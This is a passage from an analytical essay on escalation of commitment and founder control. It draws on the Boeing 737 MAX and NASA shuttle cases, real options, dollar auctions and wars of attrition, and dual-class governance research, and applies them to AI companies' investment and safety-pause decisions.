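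In October 2018, faulty sensor readings triggered the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and all 189 people aboard died. Boeing advised airlines on how pilots should respond and worked on new software while the aircraft stayed in service. In December, an analysis by the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the MAX would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody changed the software. On 10 March 2019, the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

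The estimate of 15 crashes implied a low immediate risk, because it covered several decades and a planned fleet of nearly 5,000 aircraft. If the risk were spread evenly, there was roughly a 1% chance that one of the few hundred aircraft already flying would crash in the four and a half months between the two accidents. The second crash suggests that the actual risk was much higher, although a single accident cannot prove it.

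Even after the first crash, grounding the fleet may not have been in Boeing's financial interest. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the eventual grounding at more than $18 billion. A 1-in-100 chance of losing that much has an expected cost of about $180 million, which is probably less than Boeing would have lost by voluntarily grounding the fleet for several months. Ignoring sunk costs would not have changed this comparison, as with the hypothetical release of a risky model.

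Other facts also make the sunk-cost explanation doubtful. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, took over in 2015 and so inherited the programme. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Boeing therefore had a reason to present the new aircraft as very similar to the old one, but the discount was a possible future cost, not money already spent. The MAX was also selling quickly, and in 2018 Boeing's revenue passed $100 billion for the first time, so the company had no disappointing investment to rescue.

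Risk-seeking after a loss therefore seems more likely to explain why a company keeps funding an unpopular product than why it ignores a safety warning about a popular one. But a 2003 experiment with 136 participants, cited by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, found that earlier success also delayed people's exit from failing ventures, especially when the feedback was ambiguous. Safety warnings are often ambiguous, and a company with a successful product can reassure itself with its good record.

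Neither accident shows how often companies ignore warnings. Investigators studied both because people had died, and commissions do not investigate launches that managers postponed after a warning. But Boeing kept a dangerous product in use without a controlling founder, so founder control cannot be the only thing to look for.

### Changing who decides

In 1987, the management scholars Barry Staw and Jerry Ross recommended replacing the leader of a failing project or having somebody else decide whether it should continue. They argued that people who were not responsible for the original decision would find it easier to stop. A company can change who decides without dismissing anyone, for example by giving the review to a committee that did not approve the project. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several experiments in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation.

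The evidence has since weakened. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (*Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, 2022) tried to replicate and extend the finding from Staw's original experiment. A catalogue of replications lists the result as mixed, and the first of the two experiments found no evidence of stability over time.

The new person's beliefs also matter. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiments on preferences, participants who were not responsible for the original choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Boards often promote people who helped shape the old strategy, and such successors may bring little change. When Boeing's board removed Muilenburg in December 2019, it replaced him with David Calhoun, who had been a director since 2009.

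*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested the advice on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. This is the study of selling expenses that Armstrong and colleagues cited as finding no escalation, but the full results are more complicated. Participants imagined that the company had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a customer, who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. The expected benefit of continuing was therefore $20,000, half the amount they would spend.

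Some participants read that they had authorised the budget themselves, and others read that a predecessor had. The feedback described the decision as either good or poor judgement. The table covers the 118 people who answered.

| Who authorised the budget, and the feedback | Stopped | Continued | Share continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, good judgement | 10 | 21 | 68% |
| Participant, poor judgement | 20 | 9 | 31% |
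| Predecessor, good judgement | 17 | 11 | 39% |
| Predecessor, poor judgement | 15 | 15 | 50% |

Across both kinds of feedback, 50% of participants responsible for the original decision continued, compared with 45% of those who inherited it. Inheriting the decision therefore made little difference overall, and reduced continuation only when the feedback was reassuring. Staw and Ross had also suggested telling competent managers that a failed decision had been reasonable at the time, so they would feel less need to rescue it. But here, reassurance made responsible participants much more willing to continue.

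Dunegan and colleagues concluded that companies might do better to keep the original decision makers and describe disappointing results bluntly. That is a rather strong conclusion to draw from a hypothetical exercise at one firm. The reassuring version also described stopping as saving $40,000, and the critical one as accepting a loss of $60,000, so the wording of the options may have contributed to the result. Staff who expect punishment for failure may also hide bad news, a possible effect of blame that the study did not measure. This would be particularly harmful if the news were a safety warning.

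People new to a project can still be influenced by their past decisions. Nickel and colleagues ran two experiments with innovation managers, comparing the effects of having once persisted with a failure and of having once abandoned something promising. Having abandoned something promising made managers who focus on potential gains expect more regret about stopping, which increased their escalation on a later project. Something similar could happen in safety decisions. An executive who delayed a product and then watched a competitor release a similar one without harm might be less willing to delay the next.

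Replacing people has drawbacks even when it improves judgement. Drexler and Schoar, in *Do Relationships Matter?*, found that borrowers were more likely to miss payments or default when their loan officer was on leave. The effect was smaller when the bank expected the absence. Losing a leader who understands a complex AI programme might do similar harm, although a planned handover would probably reduce it.

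New people may not correct an organisation's habits. In 2003, seventeen years after losing Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem, despite the change of personnel since Challenger.

A separate review helps only if the reviewer can insist on a delay. Thiokol's engineers gave an independent warning, but their managers, whose company relied on NASA's business, could withdraw it. In Boeing's case, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Both reviews would have been stronger if the reviewers had been outside the chain of command as well as outside the project.

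### Stopping rules and accountability

A company can also decide in advance what result would make it stop, such as exceeding a maximum budget, missing a minimum level of sales or finding that a model has a particular dangerous ability. This should reduce the ambiguity that encourages people to persist, and the software product experiment described earlier gives some support for having such a standard. A written safety limit should also make normalisation of deviance easier to spot, because anyone who wants to relax the limit has to do so openly.

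Openness may not be enough. After serious seal damage in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches that required managers to resolve the problem before flying again. The booster project's manager then waived it for each subsequent flight, including Challenger's. A stopping rule is likely to be weak if the person it restrains can waive it, or if each exception makes the next one seem more normal.

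Rigid rules can also lead companies to cancel sound projects. Suppose a sound project has a 10% chance of missing its target at each review through bad luck. If the company stops after any miss, and the reviews are independent, it has a 34% chance of cancelling the project within four reviews. Requiring two misses would reduce that risk but delay the end of a bad project. When the danger is severe, more false alarms may be acceptable, particularly if the rule calls for a temporary pause instead of cancellation.

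The last remedy is for superiors to judge managers by how carefully they made a decision (process accountability) rather than by how the project turns out (outcome accountability). Simonson and Staw reported in *Deescalation strategies* (1992) that process accountability reduced escalation, while outcome accountability tended to increase it. The explanation seemed sensible, since managers who must explain their reasoning have a reason to examine the evidence, while those whose careers depend on success have a reason to gamble on a recovery.

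In a 2021 paper, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the experiment on process accountability, keeping the materials and procedure as close to the original as they could, but did not find the same effects. They made the accountability stronger in a second experiment and still did not find them. Process accountability may have other benefits, such as leaving a record of who knew about a warning, but it no longer has good experimental support as a cure for escalation.

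*Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that process accountability works by encouraging a more balanced search for information and needs time to take effect. A short laboratory exercise might therefore miss the benefit. But people responsible for a decision have been found to search fairly evenly already and to go wrong when they weigh the evidence, so a better search seems unlikely to help. Even if the argument is right, process accountability would be of little use to a company with only a few days to decide whether to release a model.

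## When is it rational to keep investing after bad results?

Stopping rules and new leaders do harm when they end projects that should have continued. In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov (2009) reviewed the reasons managers give more money to troubled computer system projects and sorted them by who benefits. Some persistence helps nobody, some helps the manager at the company's expense, and some is justified by the company's expected gains. Only the last kind falls outside the definition of escalation. They cite research finding that managers persist to some degree after bad news in up to 40% of such projects, and they doubt that so many decisions could be errors. But errors can be common, so distinguishing them from rational persistence requires other evidence.

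### What failures reveal

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argued in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people often have good reason to respond to past spending, because it can inform them about the future, affect their reputation or limit the money and time they have left. In extracts from an earlier version, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical review of the research, they point out that the amount already invested is irrelevant only in the special case where the chance of success at each stage never changes.

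Failure can make a research programme more or less attractive to continue, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, engineers know that one of ten designs will work, and each costs $1 billion to test. At the start, they can expect to spend $5.5 billion to find it. After eight failures, they can expect to spend only $1.5 billion more, so continuing has become more attractive. In the second, there is an even chance that the approach can never work. If it can, each year brings a 50% chance of success. The chance of succeeding in the coming year is therefore 25% at first, 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so continuing becomes less attractive with each failure.

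Under the forward-looking rule, only this information matters, so who paid for it should make no difference. A company might drop the second programme if a rival had run the failed tests and published the results, but continue because it ran the tests itself. In that case, the information does not explain why the company continues.

### Keeping a losing project open

Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* that companies often operate at a loss for long periods, even when prices fall well below average running costs. He explained this by comparing business investments to financial options. A real option is the opportunity, without the obligation, to change a project's course later, and closing the project usually gives up that opportunity.

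Suppose a data centre will lose $1 billion over the next year, after which its owner will learn whether demand has recovered. There is a 30% chance that it will have, in which case the centre would earn $6 billion over the rest of its life. Otherwise, it would lose another $4 billion if it stayed open. An owner who had to choose now between closing the centre and keeping it open permanently should close it, because staying open loses $2 billion on average. But an owner who can close it next year should wait, because a 30% chance of earning $6 billion is worth $1.8 billion, which leaves an average gain of $0.8 billion after the first year's loss.

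The argument depends on closure being expensive to reverse. If reopening were free, the owner could close the centre now and return if demand recovered. In this example, staying open is better only if reopening would cost more than about $3.3 billion. Greater uncertainty also favours waiting. If the possible outcomes were a gain of $13 billion and a loss of $7 billion, the average would be the same as before, but waiting would gain $2.9 billion because the owner could still avoid the loss.

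These calculations do not include what the owner originally paid. In the acquisitions Guenzel studied, some owners paid more by chance. The higher price did not make the business any more flexible, so real options cannot explain why those owners held on longer. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for a single AI company, but they can check whether it has said what it is waiting to learn and by when, and whether it is spending as little as possible in the meantime. A company that moves the date after every disappointment, or expands the project while it waits, has a weaker claim to be holding an option.

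Hardware that ages quickly weakens the claim too. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI boom, has warned that most chips lose value as more advanced ones come out (reported in Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). If the data centre's chips lost half their earning power during the year of waiting, the possible gain would fall from $6 billion to $3 billion and waiting would lose $0.1 billion on average. Land, buildings and grid connections keep their value longer, so a company might sensibly hold on to a site while cancelling its next order of chips.

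Dixit also noted that companies delay new investments until prices are well above long-run average cost. This follows from the same reasoning, since building now gives up the chance to learn more first. The real options argument is therefore a better defence of keeping an existing data centre open than of starting another one after bad results.

Research programmes may be an exception. Desai and Chulkov describe companies that can try several technologies but will eventually use only one. Suppose one approach would certainly bring in $5 billion, while another costs $2 billion to try and has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $20 billion. The risky approach alone is worth $2 billion on average. But if delay costs little, trying it first is worth $6 billion on average, because the company can still fall back on the safe one. A company that does this will usually fail at first, and outsiders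 may mistake its sound plan for stubbornness.

### Contracts a company cannot cancel

An AI company may commit to paying for computing capacity years before it knows how much it will need. Suppose finishing a project would require another $30 billion in spending. The company owes $20 billion of this under a take-or-pay contract, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can avoid spending the other $10 billion, for staff, data and extra equipment, if it stops the project. After disappointing sales, the project's expected benefit is $25 billion.

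The company should continue because it has already spent $20 billion of the $30 billion cost. Stopping would save only the remaining $10 billion and give up a $25 billion benefit. In total, the company loses $5 billion if it continues and $20 billion if it stops. An observer who compared the benefit with the whole $30 billion would wrongly tell the company to stop.

The answer may change if another company would take over the capacity. In the forward-looking rule, income from reselling the capacity is A, the value of the assets in their best other use.

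| $ billion | No resale | Resale for 12 | Resale for 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result if the company continues | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Result if the company stops | −20 | −8 | −3 |
| Better choice | Continue | Continue | Stop |

The choice would change if the company could sell the capacity for $15 billion, three-quarters of what it owes for it, or if the supplier agreed to cancel the contract for less than $5 billion. A supplier would normally refuse such an offer, but might accept it from a customer close to bankruptcy.

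Whether a company should continue depends a good deal on whether other companies are in trouble too. Suppose the expected benefit falls to $14 billion because the company's own product is poor, while others would still pay $12 billion for the capacity. Continuing would lose $16 billion and stopping $8 billion, so the company should stop. If demand has collapsed everywhere, the capacity might fetch only $3 billion. Stopping would then lose $17 billion, so the company should continue even though its prospects are just as bad. A general slump could therefore leave many AI companies running data centres that they would not choose to build again.

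A contract can explain why a company uses capacity it has already promised to pay for, but not why it promises to pay for more. When the contract expires, the whole $30 billion becomes avoidable, and a company that renews on the same terms for a benefit of $25 billion meets the third condition for escalation. The same applies to contracts signed after the bad news. Anyone judging a company's persistence needs to know when it signed its contracts, as well as the totals.

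The sunk-cost fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an account that the British government privately regarded Concorde as a commercial disaster, but that political and legal problems prevented either government from pulling out. The review argues that the convincing examples of sunk-cost behaviour come from organisations, and that competition and similar pressures probably cause this behaviour more often than psychology does. The legal obstacles suggest that the nickname is partly unfair in Concorde's case, but they do not show that the governments were wise to accept terms that made it so hard to withdraw.

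### Rivals who may quit first

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also pays. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) follows the bidders' reasoning as the bids climb. The table extends that reasoning, with bids rising in five-cent steps. In each row, the trailing bidder must either quit or raise their bid by ten cents to take the lead.

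| Trailing bidder's choice | Result if they quit | Result if they bid and win | Total both then owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise 20 cents to 30, against a rival's 25 | −20 cents | +70 cents | 55 cents |
| Raise 45 cents to 55, against 50 | −45 cents | +45 cents | $1.05 |
| Raise 95 cents to $1.05, against $1 | −95 cents | −5 cents | $2.05 |
| Raise $1.95 to $2.05, against $2 | −$1.95 | −$1.05 | $4.05 |

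In the second row, the bidders together owe more than a dollar. In the third, even the winner will lose money. But a bidder has to pay the earlier bid either way, so each decision is whether to pay another ten cents for a chance of winning a dollar. Winning is always 90 cents better than quitting, and raising the bid is worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival will now give up is more than 10%. The bidders can therefore end up owing far more than a dollar without either of them committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

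In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) worked out the possible equilibria among fully rational players, meaning sets of strategies from which no player could gain by departing alone. In one of them, two rivals outbid each other until one quits, and whoever is behind bids again with probability 1 − 2δ/v, where δ is the size of each step and v is the value of the prize. With five-cent steps and a dollar prize, the trailing bidder continues 90% of the time and quits 10% of the time. Raising a bid by ten cents therefore gives a 10% chance of winning a dollar, so the bidder is indifferent between quitting and going on.

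Shubik had expected the auctioneer to profit, but Ødegaard and Zheng show that, averaged over all possible outcomes from the first bid, rational bidders never pay more than the prize is worth. They might pay far less, because in another equilibrium the first person bids five cents and nobody bids higher. Bidders have no way to agree on which equilibrium to play, so Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that much of the escalation seen in classrooms may come from poor coordination.

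Rational bidding may not explain all of the escalation in dollar auctions. If two bidders each quit with a 10% chance at every turn, their combined payments would reach $3 in only about 5% of the auctions in which both had bid. Shubik wrote that totals between three and five dollars were "not uncommon", though he also recommended playing at parties when spirits were high, which may have affected the bidding. The rate at which people quit would be a better test. In the rational contest, it stays at 10% however much the players have already bid, but it should fall as the bids grow if sunk costs are keeping them in.

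Many business contests resemble a war of attrition more than an auction. Each company pays a steady cost to stay in the market, and the last one left takes the prize. Jonathan Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004), a revision of Jeremy Bulow's lecture notes, sets out how often a company should quit. If staying costs c per year and the prize is worth v, a company is indifferent between quitting and staying a little longer when c = v × λ, where λ is the yearly rate at which its rival gives up, so the exit rate is c/v.

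Suppose two AI companies each lose $10 billion a year competing for a market worth $50 billion to whichever survives. Each then gives up at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the contest lasts two and a half years on average and their combined losses average $50 billion, the market's entire value. They have about a 14% chance of still competing after five years, with combined losses of $100 billion. Even then, each decision to stay was reasonable given what the companies knew when they made it.

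The formula also shows why companies may tolerate heavy losses when the prize is large. If the market were worth $200 billion, each company would quit at only a quarter of the rate. In another equilibrium, one company quits immediately because it is convinced that the other never will, and nothing is wasted. Each company therefore has a reason to convince its rival that it will never quit, even if it would.

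The size of the prize for being first in AI is disputed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the value of a lead, assuming that the chance of winning rises with each month's head start. With its numbers, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level. If the prize were $300 billion, the lead would be worth about $65 billion. But if all three companies spent that much and each gained a year, they would be level again after spending a total of about $195 billion.

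Marcus doubts that the prize is nearly that large. In the article that Ma describes, he argued that companies are building much the same product, which leads to price wars and low or negative margins, and that near-monopolies like those of today's technology giants are unlikely. If the prize were only $50 billion, a year's lead would be worth about $11 billion. Whether heavy losses are a sensible bet depends more on the size of the prize than on what the companies have already spent.

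A company that keeps investing to beat a rival should ease off when the rival leaves or falls far behind, whereas one protecting its past decisions has no such reason to change. *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty* offers a test for this kind of rivalry using share prices. In its model, the share prices of two companies move in opposite directions while each waits for the other to leave, because bad news for one raises the other's chance of winning. Investors' changing views of AI as a whole will often push both companies' shares the same way, so a researcher would have to remove those movements first.

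Such a race can continue despite the danger of an accident. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing a technology that could cause a disaster and permanently end both companies' profits. Each continues while the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster. Suppose another year of development would raise a company's profits by 10% through a better product and by another 10% through customers won from an equal rival. The company would stop when the yearly risk reached roughly 10% if it were not competing for customers, but the competition can keep the race going until the risk reaches roughly 20%.

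That limit holds when each company sees immediately that the other has stopped. If the rival takes long enough to find out, a company that stops will fall behind while the rival continues to create risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that both may then race until disaster is certain, even though neither misjudges the danger or cares about past spending. The companies in their model count only their own lost profits, so they could still stop much too late for everyone else.

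### Persistence that protects a reputation

A manager usually learns before anyone else that a project is failing. Stopping it reveals that the original decision was a mistake, which the manager can hide for a time by continuing. If the manager's future pay depends on a reputation for good judgement, the manager gains from continuing at the company's expense. Desai and Chulkov trace this explanation to a 1989 paper by Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut. They also cite a 1993 experiment by Harrison and Harrell, in which participants were more likely to continue a failing project when they believed that only they knew its prospects and that ending it would damage their reputation.

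Observers may also value consistency for its own sake. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments that recruited 3,888 people, with analysis limited to the 2,620 who passed the comprehension checks. In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive whose product was 90% complete when a competitor launched a better one. Those who read that the executive finished the product gave the executive higher ratings for integrity and benevolence than those who read that the executive cut the losses (d of about 0.4 for each). The difference in perceived ability was smaller and could have been due to chance.

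In the second experiment, participants could send part of a small bonus to someone they believed had faced the same choice. The researchers would triple the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Participants sent 60% of the bonus to people who had continued and 47% to people who had stopped. This greater trust had some basis, since in the third experiment those who chose to continue planned to return 35% of the tripled money, compared with 31% for those who chose to stop.

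Telling participants that another person would see their choice made no detectable difference to whether they persisted, though people trying to impress observers should persist more when watched. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so fully that they follow them even in private. The result is also consistent with people persisting for some unrelated reason and earning trust incidentally. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that persistence improves a person's reputation than that people persist for that purpose.

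The sums were small, and investors judging a chief executive may care more about ability than benevolence. Still, an executive who has told investors for years that computing power will decide the AI race may expect a spending cut to look like a broken promise. It is less clear whether the same applies to safety, because holding back a product after a warning might look inconsistent or might show that the company meant its promises about caution.

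Reputation can also be a good reason for the company itself to persist. A supplier that builds a power station or chip factory for one customer needs to believe that the customer will not walk away. An AI company that honours a losing commitment might get better terms on the next one. This only works if suppliers can see what the company does and expect to deal with it again. Hiding a project's poor results, however, suggests that a manager is protecting their own position.

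### How contracts can make a safety pause dearer

Contracts that make it sensible to continue after poor sales can also make it expensive to stop after a safety warning. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $6 billion over the next six months, using $4 billion of computing capacity. Tests then suggest that the model may be dangerous. The company estimates that a six-month delay would reduce its expected losses from lawsuits and lost business by $3 billion. It would not recover the sales missed during the delay.

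If the company rents capacity as it needs it, delaying the release costs $2 billion in lost profit, and it should wait. If it signed a take-or-pay contract two years earlier, it owes the $4 billion even if it delays, so the delay costs the full $6 billion. Considering only its own interests, it should then release the model, although the danger is the same in both cases. This would not be the sunk-cost fallacy, because the payment is a future cost that the company cannot avoid.

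The contract matters less if the capacity has another use. The company could run older models on it, do further safety tests or rent it to someone else. If other work brought in more than $3 billion, waiting would again be the better choice. That might be fairly easy during a shortage of computing power. A measure that restricts one model while others stay on sale may leave almost no capacity idle.

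A pause by the whole industry is harder to judge. Each company would worry less about losing customers to rivals, but if they all stopped training new models at once, there would be few buyers for their spare computing capacity. A joint pause could therefore cost companies with large fixed payments more than they had expected a pause on their own to cost.

A pause is still costly for a company that owns its equipment, because chips with a useful life of six years lose a twelfth of it in six months, whether or not anyone uses them. A company with debt must also keep making repayments while its income falls. It might run out of cash in the first few months even if it could recover the cost of the pause over several years, which is an example of the financial constraints that McAfee and colleagues describe.

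A company can limit these costs by negotiating a contract that lets it suspend payments or resell capacity if it has to hold back a model. The supplier would presumably charge more for this. Years before any test can show how dangerous its future models will be, the company has to decide whether keeping a real option to stop is worth the extra charge.

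## What does founder control do to investment and safety?

Neither a shareholder vote nor a takeover bid can remove a founder with most of the votes. How such a founder uses that freedom depends partly on the founder's share of the company's losses.

### The wedge

The founder in the earlier dual-class example had a claim on 10% of the profits but about 53% of the votes. Economists call this gap the wedge, and here it is about 43 percentage points. The wedge matters because a controlling shareholder may get gains from running the company that other shareholders do not share, known as private benefits of control. These include high pay and favourable deals with the founder's other businesses, and may also include prestige, political influence and the satisfaction of building an important technology.

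Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, worked out how the wedge affects decisions. Suppose a company could stop a project and hand P to its shareholders. If it continues, the shareholders will eventually receive S, and the controller will also get private benefits of B. (In the forward-looking rule, B was the project's expected benefit. Here it stands only for what the controller gains privately.) A controller with a share α of the profits receives αP from stopping and αS + B from continuing, and so prefers to continue if

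αS + B > αP

If L is the value that continuing destroys for shareholders, or P − S, the condition becomes

B > αL

The table applies this to a project that destroys $10 billion. The last column instead gives the largest loss a controller would accept in return for $100 million in private benefits.

| Controller's share of profits | Controller's share of a $10 billion loss | Largest loss accepted for $100 million |
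|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 billion | $200 million |
| 13% | $1.3 billion | about $770 million |
| 2% | $200 million | $5 billion |

A controller with half the profits would keep the project only if running it were personally worth more than $5 billion, which is hard to imagine. With a 2% share, the threshold falls to $200 million, which a billionaire might well pay to stay in the AI race. The problem also grows faster as the stake shrinks. Reducing the stake from 50% to 13% raises the loss the controller would accept by about $570 million, while reducing it from 13% to 2% raises that loss by more than $4 billion.

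The controller does not consider past spending in this calculation and makes no mistake. But the company still invests when a forecast of its own gains would not justify investing, so the decision can meet the test for escalation.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2018), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, argue that the threat of dismissal restrains a chief executive without control, even one who owns very little of the company. A majority owner cannot be dismissed but bears most of the losses from bad decisions. A controller with a small stake faces neither restraint. Controllers can also reduce their stakes after a company lists. In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, passed a plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg keep control while selling two-thirds of his shares, leaving him with about 4% of the company. It dropped the plan in 2017. Bebchuk served as an expert in the litigation over the plan,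 so he was not a detached observer.

Even a controller with a tiny stake faces some limits. Bebchuk and colleagues point out that courts may protect minority shareholders, and that investors will pay less for new shares if the controller has a reputation for exploiting shareholders. Debt can also constrain the controller, because interest payments leave less money for the controller's favourite projects and lenders often write restrictions into their contracts. These limits should matter most at AI companies that need to keep raising money. A company that funds its data centres from the profits of an older business has less need to keep investors happy.

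### How companies with a wide wedge spend money

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) tested these ideas on American companies between 1995 and 2003. In its largest sample, officers and directors held an average of 67% of the votes and 39% of the claims on profits. The paper measured the wedge between the two as each company's ratio of votes to claims on profits.

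Where the ratio of insiders' share of the votes to their share of the profits was higher, investors put a lower value on each extra dollar of cash a company held, presumably because they expected managers to waste more of it. In years when a company raised capital spending by at least 5%, the estimates imply that an extra dollar of that spending raised shareholders' wealth by about 77 cents where the ratio was one, but by only about 20 cents where it was four. The gain disappears at a ratio of about five, which a founder with 12% of the profits and 60% of the votes would reach. Most companies in the study had much lower ratios, so the estimate is very uncertain at that level.

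The acquisition results come closer to showing how companies respond to bad news. If a company's shares fall after it announces a purchase, its managers can still withdraw. Among the quarter of deals that investors received worst, the predicted chance of withdrawal was 9.3% at companies with the lowest ratios and 0.6% at those with the highest. However, the sample contained only 24 withdrawn deals, and a fall in the share price does not prove that a purchase is bad.

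These results fit the formula, but they do not establish that the wedge caused the poor decisions. Incompetent managers, for instance, might both invest badly and seek extra votes to protect their jobs. Masulis and colleagues found much the same results after adjusting for past performance, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out every such explanation. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, add that the ratio rises both when insiders gain votes and when their share of the profits falls, so the Masulis study cannot separate the two effects.

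*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) separated the effect of insiders' share of the profits from the effect of their votes. Companies were worth more where insiders had a larger share of the profits and less where they had more votes. The estimates were similar but less certain under a statistical method intended to isolate cause and effect. Adams and Ferreira judge that only the finding about profits holds under all of the paper's methods. This is roughly what the formula predicts. Once a founder has secure control, more votes change nothing, and the founder's share of the profits determines how much waste they will tolerate.

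It is less clear that founder control leads to too much spending. *Incentives vs. Control*, an earlier working paper by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, reported that capital spending was higher where insiders had a larger share of the profits and lower where they had more votes. The paper suggested that secure managers invest too little. A controller might prefer a quiet life. The dual-class companies of that period also included many family and media businesses, whose owners may have been much less ambitious than the founders of AI companies.

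### The case for letting founders decide

Share prices are a good guide to waste only if investors understand the project. The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argued in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) that founders value control because it lets them pursue a plan that investors cannot yet assess or do not believe in. If the plan works, every shareholder benefits in proportion to their stake, so the founder is not taking anything from them. A project that investors expect to destroy $10 billion may create value instead, in which case the formula gives no reason to stop it.

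Chemmanur and Jiao make a similar argument about projects that take a long time to pay off, using a 2012 model that Adams and Ferreira describe. Suppose a founder can choose a quick project worth $10 billion or a slow one worth $15 billion that will look like a failure for several years. If there is a 40% chance that impatient shareholders will replace the founder and scrap the slow project, leaving it worthless, its expected value is $9 billion, so the founder chooses the quick one. A founder with secure control can choose the slow project and make the company worth $5 billion more.

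The same security protects founders who are wrong. If the slow project turns out to be worth $4 billion, choosing it costs the company $6 billion. On these figures, shareholders benefit from secure control only if the founder is right more than about 55% of the time. The case for founder control at an AI company therefore depends on whether the founder judges future demand better than the market does, which is difficult to establish until the data centres have been running for years.

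Founders who run their own companies seem to invest differently. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that founders ran 11% of the largest public companies in the United States. These companies spent more on research and capital investment than those run by successors, and made more focused acquisitions. Between 1993 and 2002, an equal investment in each would have beaten a benchmark by 8.3% a year, or 4.4% after allowing for other differences between the companies and their chief executives. In Ohio State University's *Companies Led By Their Founders Are Winners On The Stock Market*, Fahlenbrach remarked that many entrepreneurs consider the company their life's achievement. That could make them better at running it, but also reluctant to close any part of it.

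A founder who is chief executive does not necessarily have control. Adams and Ferreira found that most founder-led companies that listed between 2000 and 2025 had a single class of shares. Fahlenbrach's results are therefore better evidence for keeping founders in charge than for making them impossible to remove.

Selection bias could also make founders look more effective than they are. Imagine 100 founder-led companies where the founder makes no difference to performance. By luck, 50 gain 10% in value and 50 lose 10%. If 25 of the losers then fail or replace their founder, the 75 founder-led companies that remain have an average gain of 3.3%. A researcher who looked only at these companies would wrongly credit that gain to their founders.

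The bias is smaller in a study of later share returns, because the price a new investor pays already reflects the company's past success. It can also work against founders. In a working paper on founder chief executives, Almeida and his co-authors found that founders were more likely to step down after good performance, which leaves a weaker group of founders in office. After allowing for this, they still found that companies did better under their founders. But *Til Death Do Us Part* (Fitzgerald, 2022) lists several studies that found founder chief executives had a negative effect on performance.

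Companies also do not adopt dual-class shares at random. Using Jay Ritter's database of stock market listings, Adams and Ferreira estimate that the share of newly listed American companies with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to 35% in 2025. They cite Aggarwal and colleagues, who attribute much of an earlier part of this rise to founders' bargaining power. When private investors have plenty of money, a founder with a promising company can insist on control. Investors' enthusiasm may therefore produce both a high valuation and a dual-class structure, even if the structure adds nothing to the company's value.

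Share returns after a listing are not a simple test of founder control either. If investors expect a controller to waste a fifth of the company's value, they will pay only $80 for a share that would otherwise be worth $100, and can then earn a normal return on the $80. Adams and Ferreira describe a study of 2,622 listings in the 1990s in which dual-class companies sold for less relative to their earnings, but their later returns were not unusually low. In another study they review, covering 2001 to 2017, holders of low-vote shares in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class companies without a controlling family. The extra return could come from the founders' skill, or it could compensate shareholders for the risk that the family will mistreat them.

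### Why the advantage may fade

A founder's special knowledge is probably most valuable when a company is young. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) compared 563 newly listed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones, as Adams and Ferreira recount. They used Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. At the end of the year of listing, q averaged 3.20 for dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted until about the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh.

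This helps reconcile the evidence for and against founder control. Only dual-class companies run by founders under 49 had the early premium, so it may reflect talent or fresh ideas. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the wedge had widened. Over the first eight years, insiders' average share of the profits fell from 44% to 34%. According to the formula, a controller would then accept a loss about 30% larger for the same private benefits. The change is fairly modest, so the founders' advantage may also have faded for other reasons.

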